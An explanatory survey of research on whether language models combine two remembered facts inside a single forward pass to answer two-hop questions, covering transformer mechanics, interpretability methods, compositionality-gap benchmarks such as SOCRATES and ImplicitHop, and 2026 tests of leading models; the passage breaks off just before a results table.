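# Whether language models compose relations internally to answer two-hop factual questions

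## Two-hop questions and what composing relations would mean

A two-hop factual question depends on two facts joined by an entity that the question doesn't name. For example, to answer "In which city was the author of the novel *Ulysses* born?", someone who doesn't already know the answer would first recall that James Joyce wrote *Ulysses*, then that Joyce was born in Dublin. Large language models often answer such questions immediately, without writing any intermediate step, such as Joyce's name. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network when a model does this. The network may identify Joyce and then look up his birthplace, or it may reach Dublin by a process that doesn't involve Joyce.

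The notation here follows Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and treat the relation as a function that takes the subject to the object. In the example e1 is *Ulysses*, r1 is "author", e2 is James Joyce, r2 is "city of birth" and e3 is Dublin:

r1(e1) = e2, r2(e2) = e3, and so e3 = r2(r1(e1)).

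Each application of a relation is a hop, and e2 is the bridge entity. A function has one value per input, so Yang and colleagues use only facts with a single right answer or one clearly best-known answer, such as a person's birthplace. This usually rules out relations like "child of".

The formula defines the correct answer but not how a model reaches it. Yang and colleagues point out that this matters for correcting a model's stored facts. If the model infers combined facts from simple ones, correcting a simple fact can also correct the combined facts that depend on it, but if it stores the combined facts separately, those must be edited too. It is also unclear why models often answer both single questions correctly but get the combined one wrong, a shortfall known as the compositionality gap.

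### One forward pass

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller Llama 3 model from Meta and 80 in the larger. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. Running the whole input through all the layers once is called a forward pass, and it produces one next token. A model that answers "Dublin" immediately must produce the first token of "Dublin" in a single forward pass.

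Each layer does two things to each vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for token i at layer ℓ as

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ),

where x is the hidden state, a comes from the attention part of the layer and m from the feedforward part. The layer adds to what is already there, so the vector works as a running workspace. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, and it moves it one way: a position can read itself and the positions before it. The feedforward part works on each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a memory of keys and values, in which a pattern in the incoming vector (the key) triggers the addition of stored information (the value). After the last layer the model multiplies the final position's vector by a vocabulary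 matrix, which gives a score for every token it could write next.

In this design, each layer has its own weights and runs once per forward pass, from the bottom up, so the network may complete the first hop of a two-hop question too late to perform the second. Suppose the feedforward weights of layer 10 store the link from Joyce to Dublin. If a question names Joyce, the vector at his name already identifies him when it reaches layer 10, so the network can use the link. In the *Ulysses* question, the network must first identify Joyce. If it does so only at layer 15, layer 10 has already run on a vector that didn't identify him, and the forward pass can't return to it. Other token positions don't help, since attention at layer 10 can read only what layer 9 and below have produced. The network would need a second copy of the Dublin fact above layer 15, or it would have to identify Joyce earlier.

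The model can avoid this problem by writing the name down. Once "James Joyce" is part of the text, it enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer, so layer 10 can use it. This is one reason why chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, could help with facts that the model already stores.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggest this ordering problem as a possible cause of wrong two-hop answers. Something similar happens in models that take pictures as well as text. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares several such models with the text-only models they are built on. The text-only models look up facts in early feedforward layers at the entity's position. When the entity is shown in a picture, those early layers are inactive at its position, and only later layers at the last position contribute.

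### Recalling one fact

Researchers better understand how a model gets from "Joyce" to "Dublin" when the prompt names Joyce. Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, about 1,200 single-fact prompts each and blocked attention links to see which ones the correct answer depended on. They describe three steps. First, feedforward layers early in the model add facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name, whether or not the prompt asks for them. For "Iron Man", the hidden state in GPT-2 points to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Second, information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt. Third, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the subject vector. When the researchers blocked the links from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability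 of the answer fell by up to 60%.

Later work complicates this picture. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for a minimal set of layers that can turn the vector for, say, Angela Merkel into one from which the model can produce her mother tongue. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, these sets usually contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one alternative set that ran deeper. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that Qwen models also keep a substantial share of their facts in early attention layers, not just in feedforward layers.

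So "the fact in layer 10" is a simplification. The deeper backup routes could also make the ordering problem less severe, since a model that identifies the bridge entity in a late layer might still retrieve the second fact through one of them. This is a guess, because Hochman and colleagues tested only single facts, not two-hop questions.

### Relation maps

The whole process of recalling an object from a subject amounts to a function on vectors. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines such a function R, or relation map, for each relation. If s is the subject's vector and o is the object's, R(s) is close to o whenever the fact holds. The same map has to work for every subject, so the "author" map should take the vector for *Ulysses* to Joyce's and the vector for *The Trial* to Franz Kafka's. For some relations, a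 linear map is a good approximation.

In these terms, composing means applying the "city of birth" map to the output of the "author" map. Hernandez and colleagues describe a map as taking a subject vector from an intermediate layer, where it already encodes facts about the subject, and producing a vector at the last layer, where it can be decoded into a word. The first map's output is therefore at too late a layer for the second map to use, and it may also be in the wrong form. To compose the two within one forward pass, the network would have to complete the author step at an earlier layer and produce a vector that the second map can use as its subject.

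### Four routes to Dublin

In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) outline four strategies a model could use to answer a two-hop question. Their example asks for the first letter of the colour of a banana, but all four strategies also apply to the *Ulysses* question. A model could use more than one. Yang and colleagues expect predictions to combine several pathways, from shallow word association to proper multi-step inference, and they warn that a pathway can exist without determining the answer.

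In **sequential composition**, the network computes Joyce and then uses Joyce to compute Dublin. Biran and colleagues start from a strong version of this idea, in which the same kind of lookup runs twice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that this version holds generally. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, they call it the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, meaning that each hop has its own range of layers and the ranges follow the order of the hops.

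In **direct answering**, the network treats "birthplace of the author of" as a single relation, with one combined map from novels to cities. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), whose tasks include going from a book to its author's birth year, defines this route as getting from e1 to e3 with no readily detectable representation of e2. The combined map can range from a general rule that works for novels it has not encountered in this role to a memorised list of pairs, such as *Ulysses* with Dublin and *The Trial* with Prague.

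A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question through a shortcut, without composing the two relations. *Ulysses* is set in Dublin, and writing about the book often mentions the city, so a model could say "Dublin" when asked where its author was born, even with no information about who wrote it. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call this a subject-object shortcut. They also describe a relation-object shortcut, in which the answer is a common one after the words of the relation, as London might be after "born in the city of". Deleting part of the question is one way to detect both. Biran and colleagues ask for the spouse of the performer of the song "Imagine", and discard the item if the model still says Yoko Ono when the prompt reads "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer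 is".

In **parallel recall**, the first hop yields several candidates, and the second hop works on all of them at once. For the banana, Shalev and colleagues imagine yellow, brown and green being active together, with the letters y, b and g becoming more active along with them. For *Ulysses*, Joyce might be strongly active and Tennyson, who wrote a poem of the same name, weakly active. Liu and colleagues propose a looser variant, in which the lower layers recall a broad range of related material, including entities from later hops, and attention in higher layers selects from it. The answer can then be readable before the bridge entity. They saw this reversed order in questions with three and four hops, but not in two-hop questions.

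Three kinds of observation can tell these accounts apart. The table takes the replacement of Joyce by Kafka as its example.

| Account | Bridge entity in the hidden states | Joyce replaced by Kafka | Novel combinations of known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential composition | Joyce appears, and before Dublin | The answer becomes Prague | Succeed, if layers above the first lookup hold the second fact |
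| Direct answering | No detectable Joyce on the way to the answer | No change | Fail for a new pair of relations; succeed for a new novel only if the combined map is a general rule |
| Shortcut | Joyce unnecessary, though he may appear as an associate of the book | No change | Fail, unless the frequent answer happens to be right |
| Parallel recall | Several candidates at once, perhaps with Dublin already among them | A partial shift towards Prague | Succeed where recall of both parts is strong; errors tend to fit a rival candidate |

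Finding Joyce in the hidden states is the weakest evidence of the three columns. When a model recalls a single fact, its early layers may also add other facts about the subject to the subject's vector. If so, the vector for *Ulysses* probably contains Joyce whatever the question is, and quite possibly Dublin too. Joyce's presence fits every account except direct answering, and even a model that answers directly could have Joyce in the vector without using that information.

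A model can't have memorised the link between e1 and e3 if no training text brought them together, so new combinations are much harder to answer without composing. But a model could still use a general combined map to answer correctly when only the novel is new, so a cleaner test uses two relations that the model has never seen joined. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect compositional processing to do better on unseen combinations, but call this an untested intuition. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, since a network that composes well elsewhere may lack the second fact it needs in its upper layers.

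### Reading hidden states and changing them

The **logit lens** multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the vocabulary matrix, which the model normally applies only after the last layer. This produces a ranking of possible next tokens. If "Joyce" ranks near the top at layer 15, the hidden state there already contains information about Joyce in the form the model uses for its output.

The logit lens works badly in early layers. **Patchscopes**, a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), copies the hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue writing from there. Biran and colleagues use a prompt that describes a few well-known names and ends in a placeholder "x", which they replace with the hidden state. If the model then names and describes John Lennon, they count the state as encoding him. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers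 above the insertion point can contribute information of their own. For example, a hidden state that encoded only *Ulysses* might be decoded as Joyce because those layers supplied the author.

**Patching** replaces a hidden state with one from another run to see how the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in which one runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves its internal vectors, and writes some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. For a two-hop question, one could copy a state from the run on *The Trial* into the run on *Ulysses* and check whether the answer changes to Prague. A state that already encodes Prague along with Kafka would change the answer without any second hop, so the state has to be chosen carefully.

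The two reading methods show what information is present in a hidden state, while patching tests whether the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three hidden values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is only a copy of i + j + k. Anyone who inspected the network would also find i + j, which looks like the intermediate step of a two-step addition but has no effect on the output.

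Trained networks can also hold information that they don't need for a task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. They could read the nesting depth from the hidden states, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking only the attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points.

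Internal states can also affect a model's output when little can be decoded from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. It reports that patching certain middle-layer states changes the count, although simple classifiers trained to read the count from those states recover little. Similarly, failing to find Joyce in a model's states does not establish that the model answered a two-hop question directly, because Joyce may be represented in a form that the method cannot read.

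Patching also has limitations. Copying a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether the state is enough to restore the answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the answer needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that neither result implies the other. Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, in an idealised case with simple connections, this approach misses 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible interactions with two sites and 71% with five. For example, if a model reaches Dublin both through Joyce and through the setting of *Ulysses*, removing Joyce alone doesn't change the answer, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model had never composed anything.

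## How often models that know both facts answer the combined question

A model may get a two-hop question wrong because it lacks one of the two facts. To rule this out, researchers ask three questions per item, for example: who wrote *Ulysses*, where James Joyce was born, and where the author of *Ulysses* was born. They keep only the items for which the model answers both single questions correctly. The compositionality gap is the share of these items for which it gets the combined question wrong.

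Suppose a model attempts 1,000 such items (the numbers are invented) and answers 350 of the combined questions correctly. It knows both single facts for 500 items and answers the combined question correctly for 300 of them. It misses the other 200, so the gap is 40%. The remaining 50 correct answers are on items where the model couldn't state at least one of the single facts, so it probably guessed or used a shortcut.

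Some of the 300 correct answers may not have involved composing anything internally, so Yang and colleagues use a stricter measure, latent composability, which excludes the doubtful cases. Suppose the model still answers 80 of the 300 correctly when the novel's title is missing from the question, and in another 20 it writes "James Joyce" before "Dublin". Excluding these 100 items leaves 200 correct answers out of 400, so latent composability is 50%. Without the exclusions it would be 60%, which is 100% minus the gap.

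Both measures can mislead when the models being compared know different facts. A larger model usually knows more of the obscure facts, so it is scored on more items, and the facts in those extra items are probably harder to combine. Its gap could be larger even if it did better than the smaller model on every item scored for both. Yang and colleagues compare models only on items whose single facts all of the models know.

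### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

The measure comes from Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Their celebrity set has 8,693 questions of 17 kinds. Each leads from a celebrity to a country or a year, and from there to, say, the country's calling code or the winner of that year's Masters golf tournament. The models kept failing combined questions even when they had answered both single questions correctly. Making the models larger did not by itself solve the problem, according to the summary in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026). The measure is still used, although newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.

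Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test on newer models and more kinds of task. They show the model ten solved examples, such as a book title followed by its author's birth year, and then a new title. The model has to infer the task from the examples alone. Nine of their 18 tasks are factual, and the rest involve things like arithmetic, antonyms and colours. The gap of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. How often the model knew both steps of a task did not correlate with how often it got the combination right.

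A comparison of more models pooled four tasks with 100 examples each. Two are factual and ask for the capital of the country a park is in and the birth year of a book's author. The other two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym and for twice the sum of a number and 100.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the last |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1B to 405B parameters | 72% | 39% |
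| OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, then the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap, but by less each time, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the 70B Llama model and the instruction-tuned 405B one. The reasoning models' smaller gaps don't show that they compose better within a forward pass, because Khandelwal and Pavlick let them write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first. Surprisingly, o4-mini still failed on 18% of the questions for which it knew both facts, even though it could reason before answering.

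Part of this gap may come from models failing to work out what the examples have in common, rather than failing to compose facts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70B Llama model came much closer to closing it.

Small models still often fail to combine two facts they know. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of well-known facts. The models answered nearly every single-fact question but only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined ones. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Even these scores probably overstate how often the models combine the facts. One chain runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to its capital, and a model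 hardly needs France to get from the Eiffel Tower to Paris.

### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in the celebrity questions from 2022. They searched Dolma, a large public training corpus, for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one for 85% of the questions, and for every question in three of the 17 kinds, including questions about the capital of the celebrity's country. A correct answer to a question with such a document is therefore weak evidence of composition, though one shared document doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut.

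They then built SOCRATES, a question set designed to leave as few shortcuts as possible. They started with about 100,000 candidate items from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and applied several filters.

The most important filter removes questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training data. Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of most leading models, so Yang and colleagues used six public training corpora, about 4.8 billion documents in total, as a stand-in. They dropped an item if any name of the first entity appeared in the same document as any name of the answer, which removed about two thirds of the candidates.

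The set also leaves out questions that a model could answer correctly because of a coincidence. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in the United States in 1984, when the country hosted the Summer Olympics, so a model asked which country hosted the Games in her birth year could get the answer from her birthplace. Universities and people whose names give away the country are left out too. To find these, the researchers asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the item if either guessed correctly.

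The model might also guess from the wording of the relation. To check for this, the researchers delete part of the question, much as Biran and colleagues did with "Imagine". If a model still names the right Olympic host country when "the person" replaces Scarlett Johansson in the prompt, the researchers don't count its correct answer to the full question. This control has become common. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), which studies two-hop questions in several languages, includes a version of each question without the first entity, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of?"

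For comparison, Yang and colleagues built a second set with nearly the same mix of question types but none of these precautions. Averaged over models, latent composability on SOCRATES was about a third of that on the comparison set. Results from tests without such controls, including most of those in the table above, therefore probably overstate how often models compose.

The public corpora only approximate the models' training data, so some shortcuts could remain. To check, the researchers took the questions whose bridge entity is a country and also dropped those whose first entity and answer appear together in a Google search. Among the five models with enough questions left to measure, latent composability fell by an average of only 3% in relative terms.

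Yang and colleagues could test OLMo 7B more thoroughly because its developers released its training text in order, along with copies of the model saved during training. They selected items whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 of these, the model knew both single facts at some point and never seemed to be guessing. It answered the combined question correctly at some point in 13 of the 110 cases, and in 12 of those 13 only after it had learned both single facts. We would expect that order if the model were composing the facts, and it can't have memorised a link that never appeared in training. But the researchers tested 557 saved copies, which gave the model many chances to answer correctly by luck, and 13 out of 110 is a low rate in any case.

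### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families on the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are dated, but the contrast between types of bridge entity is still the most informative result. The table shows latent composability for the two best models.

| | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
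| Number of questions | 7,232 | 166 | 6,975 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is based. A typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The overall figure of about 8% is nearly meaningless, because almost all the questions left after filtering have a year as the intermediate answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same models would have looked strong on a set made up mostly of country questions.

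It isn't obvious why the type of bridge entity matters so much, since the models know both single facts in every item counted. Facts about years also aren't hard to use once the year is written out. When the models wrote out their steps, they did about as well on year questions as on country questions.

Yang and colleagues guess that training text more often combines facts through a country than through a year. Text about a Cambodian university, for example, might also mention Cambodia's capital, currency or language, even if it never mentions the anthem. A model could learn from this to retrieve facts about Cambodia when the university is mentioned. Few texts similarly link a minor actor to other facts about the actor's birth year.

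They call this an untested hypothesis, but a later experiment supports it on a small scale. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on invented biographies that link people as friends and enemies. It correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but almost no two-hop ones. When the training text also included combined facts about some of the people, the model could answer new combined questions about those people, but never about the others. If large models learn in the same way, their success with countries may depend on what their training text included about each university or person, rather than on a general ability to apply one relation after another.

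The failure may also start at the first hop. When Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, they could decode the country from its hidden states more often than the year. The model may therefore never form a usable "1984" to apply the second relation to, though failure to decode a year is weak evidence that it is absent.

The difference may also arise because the two groups of questions differ in more than the bridge entity. Of the 166 country questions, 101 go from a university to its country to that country's anthem. Only country questions ask for an anthem, and only year questions ask for a Nobel laureate, so the set can't show whether the country or the anthem explains the difference. The 80% figure shows that the best models of 2024 could compose certain facts with little help from shortcuts, but the questions are too narrow a sample to represent countries in general.

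### Answering at once or writing out the steps

GPT-4o's score on SOCRATES rose from 7.6% when it answered immediately to 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. It got almost no questions right when answering immediately but wrong when reasoning in writing. Increasing model size also improved scores far more with written reasoning than without it. Latent composability, the score without written reasoning, was only 6.7 percentage points higher for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini on the items both could attempt.

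Written reasoning could help because the instruction to reason prompts the model to approach the question differently, or because the model needs the bridge entity in the text. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step but only internally, with a hint to work out the person's birth year first and use it. Its latent composability was 6.1%, no better than without the instruction. When the model wrote out its steps and still failed, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96% of cases.

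This fits the ordering problem, which writing out "1984" would avoid. But a model that writes the year also runs extra forward passes before it answers, and this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having the intermediate answer written out from the benefit of the extra computation.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

A model that fails to combine two remembered facts may be unable to apply one relation after another, or it may be able to but fail to retrieve the facts where it needs them. One way to tell which is to put the facts in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recall them.

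Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, did this with chains of one to six facts from Wikidata. They chose 30 relations with a single right answer, such as director, founder, father and birth year, and built 200 chains of each length between popular entities. They gave the facts to the models in three ways:

- **From memory.** The prompt contains only the question. A chain counts only if the model answers each of its single facts correctly when asked separately.
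- **From the prompt.** The prompt states the facts under invented names, which makes memory useless. It also contains 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model has to follow the right chain from its start.
- **From both.** The prompt states the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains.

With their reasoning modes off, three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory and 100% when the prompt contained the facts. The difference remained for longer chains. With three hops, all three models answered at least 94% from the prompt. With four, none answered more than 12% from memory, while Kimi answered 81% from the prompt.

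Even with the facts in the prompt, the models didn't get far beyond this. Kimi's accuracy fell to 58% at five hops and 29% at six. DeepSeek did no better than chance from five hops on, and Nemotron at six. The models did much better when they could use both the prompt and their memory. At six hops they answered 36% to 71% of questions correctly with both, against 4% to 29% with the prompt alone and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Real names may have helped for reasons other than composing, since a model could use what it remembers to rule out some decoys.

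The difference between the 8% on SOCRATES and the 37% to 64% here can't be read as improvement in the models, because the mix of questions and the controls also differ. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which two entities that aren't neighbours have a direct link in Wikidata, and chains in which one entity's name contains the name of a later one. These filters don't cover the training text, where a film and its director's birth year, which have no direct link in Wikidata, could easily appear on the same web page. Some of the successes from memory may therefore be shortcuts, which would make the true difference between memory and prompt even larger.

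When the facts are in the prompt, these models can follow a two-step chain without writing out the steps, so their failures from memory must have something to do with recall. The ordering problem may explain this, because it should be less severe for facts in the prompt. Attention can fetch those facts at many different layers, so it matters less how late the model identifies the bridge entity. This explanation is still a guess, because Detkov and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

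Models can fail even when the facts are in the prompt. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random network with 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links away from a given one. The three large models could name a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models showed the same pattern. This task is harder than following a chain of facts in at least one way. While a novel has one author, a point in these networks has three neighbours on average, so the model has to choose a path and check that it doesn't lead back to the start or to another direct neighbour.

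### Why smaller models fail with the facts in front of them

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the perfect two-hop scores from the prompt. He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. Some were ordinary transformers, and others replaced attention with designs that need less compute. He then asked them a two-hop question that he considers about the simplest possible.

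The prompt gives the birth years of three people, for example that Ann was born in 1987. It then pairs each of them with a new person born in the same year, for example by stating that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". A model that picks one of the three years at random is right 33.3% of the time.

Nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of that. Only the 8B transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. The models could read the prompt, since they gave the right year at least 99% of the time when it stated the year directly, among five people. Allen-Zhu got similar results with other wordings, other attributes such as cities, and prompts with three worked examples.

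If the 8B transformers picked one of the three years at random whenever they didn't work out the answer, a score of 50% means they worked out only about a quarter of the questions. A model that works out a share p of the questions and guesses on the rest scores p + (1 − p)/3, which equals 0.5 when p = 0.25.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that the skill appears only at large scale. Allen-Zhu's best models had only begun to show it at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and he expects that larger models may well learn it. The open models in ImplicitHop are much larger, and they were trained further after pretraining, whereas Allen-Zhu tested his models straight after pretraining. Neither paper varies both size and further training on the same question, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Prompt length can't be the main difference, since the large models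 had to find their chain among 16 decoys, while Allen-Zhu's models failed on seven short sentences.

His test also shows that a network may be capable of composition and still not do it. In his prompts the birth years come first. By the time a transformer reads that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, it has already read Ann's year, 1987, and attention could attach that year to Bob immediately. The final question would then need only one lookup. The smaller transformers have enough layers to do this but hadn't learned to. Allen-Zhu draws a similar lesson from his experiments more generally, that a model may not learn a computation its architecture allows. His remedy is to put simple two-hop examples into the training text early on.

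If he is right, the ordering problem can't fully explain failures from memory, at least in small models, because they can fail to combine two facts even when they don't have to recall either.

### Unstable knowledge and other sources of error

All these tests count a model as knowing a fact if it answers the single question correctly. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, argue that this is too generous, because a model may get a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. If it fails on the combined question, the standard measure counts this as a failure to compose, although the model may just have failed to recall one of the facts.

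They therefore ask for each fact in four wordings and count an item only if the model answers correctly every time and also answers each single question as it appears in the combined one. Their combined questions draw on 79 facts about historical dates. The stricter rule removed 15% to 44% of the items the usual rule would have kept. The measured failure rate fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

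The objection is right, but it explains only a small part of the gap in their data. Models that know the facts equally well can differ greatly in how well they combine them. Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepHermes-3 all gave stable answers to 88% to 90% of the single questions. On questions that combined two facts, they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time, respectively. Each of these figures is based on 25 items or fewer, but the difference between 0% and 47% is too large for unstable knowledge to explain.

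It's uncertain how well this carries over to the two-hop questions considered here. Yu and colleagues mostly ask models to compare dates, for example which of two events came first. These questions have no bridge entity, so a model can look up the two dates independently. The standard prompt in their study also asks for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. A half-known fact might cause more errors when the model has to recall it without writing out any reasoning. If so, the correction for SOCRATES or ImplicitHop could be larger than ten points, but none of the sources discussed here measures it.

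Grading errors also make models look worse at composition than they are. Yu and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade answers. When a person checked 225 of its decisions, it had accepted only 56% of the answers that the person accepted. In a separate review of 251 apparent failures to compose, 70 were problems of format or scoring.

The wording of the prompt affected accuracy about as much as unstable knowledge did. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 122 combined questions in three formats, using only questions whose underlying facts had passed their test for stable knowledge. The model answered 26% correctly when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning, 20% when it asked only for the answer in a fixed format, and 16% when it asked in plain text. Much of the difference came from refusals, which rose from 3% of questions with the reasoning prompt to 46% with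 the plain-text prompt. The model gave the same answer in all three formats to only 24 of the 122 questions.

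## How the leading models of 2026 do without written reasoning

On SOCRATES, the best models of 2024 immediately answered only 6% to 7% of the questions whose intermediate answer is a year. Newer models do much better on similar questions. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested models on questions whose intermediate answer is usually a number, and the best got 60% right.

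One of his examples is the question of which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The first hop goes from Tesla to 86, the bridge entity, and the second goes from 86 to radon. The number 86 does not appear in the question.

Most of the questions start from a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives or the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Others give the number outright, as in a question asking for the motto of the 35th state to join the union. The number then leads to an element, to the US state that joined the union in that position, or to the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Another hop can go from a state to its motto or from an award winner to a birth year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a three-hop question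 asking for the motto of the state whose place in the order of joining equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera".

Numbers can link facts that nobody would otherwise connect. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla's death and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the pair. Greenblatt relied on these odd pairings to prevent memorisation, whereas Yang and colleagues searched training text. To limit guessing, he chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. He also avoided descriptions that work almost as names. "The 17th US president" appears so often with Andrew Johnson's name that a question about that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

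Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. Its errors without written reasoning therefore come almost entirely from failing to combine the facts rather than from not knowing them. Older models may also score lower because they know fewer of the facts.

The table shows two models' scores when they had to answer immediately. "Filler" is meaningless text after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300.

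| | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

With its best prompt format, GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. The three-hop score is low enough that it may have been guessing. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

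Accuracy drops more steeply at four hops than accumulated errors would predict. If Gemini had a 60% chance of making each additional hop, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions (0.6 × 0.6) and 22% of four-hop ones. The 36% is close to the 34% it scored, but the 22% is far above chance. The calculation is rough because the longer questions also use a different mix of facts, but it suggests that the models run out of some resource, perhaps layers, after the third hop.

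The leading models can follow longer chains if they don't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt gave them prompts with tables listing every possible step, such as each year's Nobel laureate, and repeated the question and the tables. Opus 4.5 then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The open models in ImplicitHop also did much better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had to recall them.

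The choice of facts also affects the results. When Greenblatt kept only questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. He suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini fell because it is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the easier set leaves out.

### Adding two facts and then looking up a third

Another of Greenblatt's experiments separates the difficulty of recalling several facts from the difficulty of recalling them in order. It began with a January 2023 prediction by the researcher Leo Gao that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can recall 92 and 76 independently, then add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave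 the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

The harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum, 76 + 6 = 82, is easier, but the model then has to use it to recall that element 82 is lead. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

Greenblatt then built larger sets of both kinds, with these results for each model's better prompt format:

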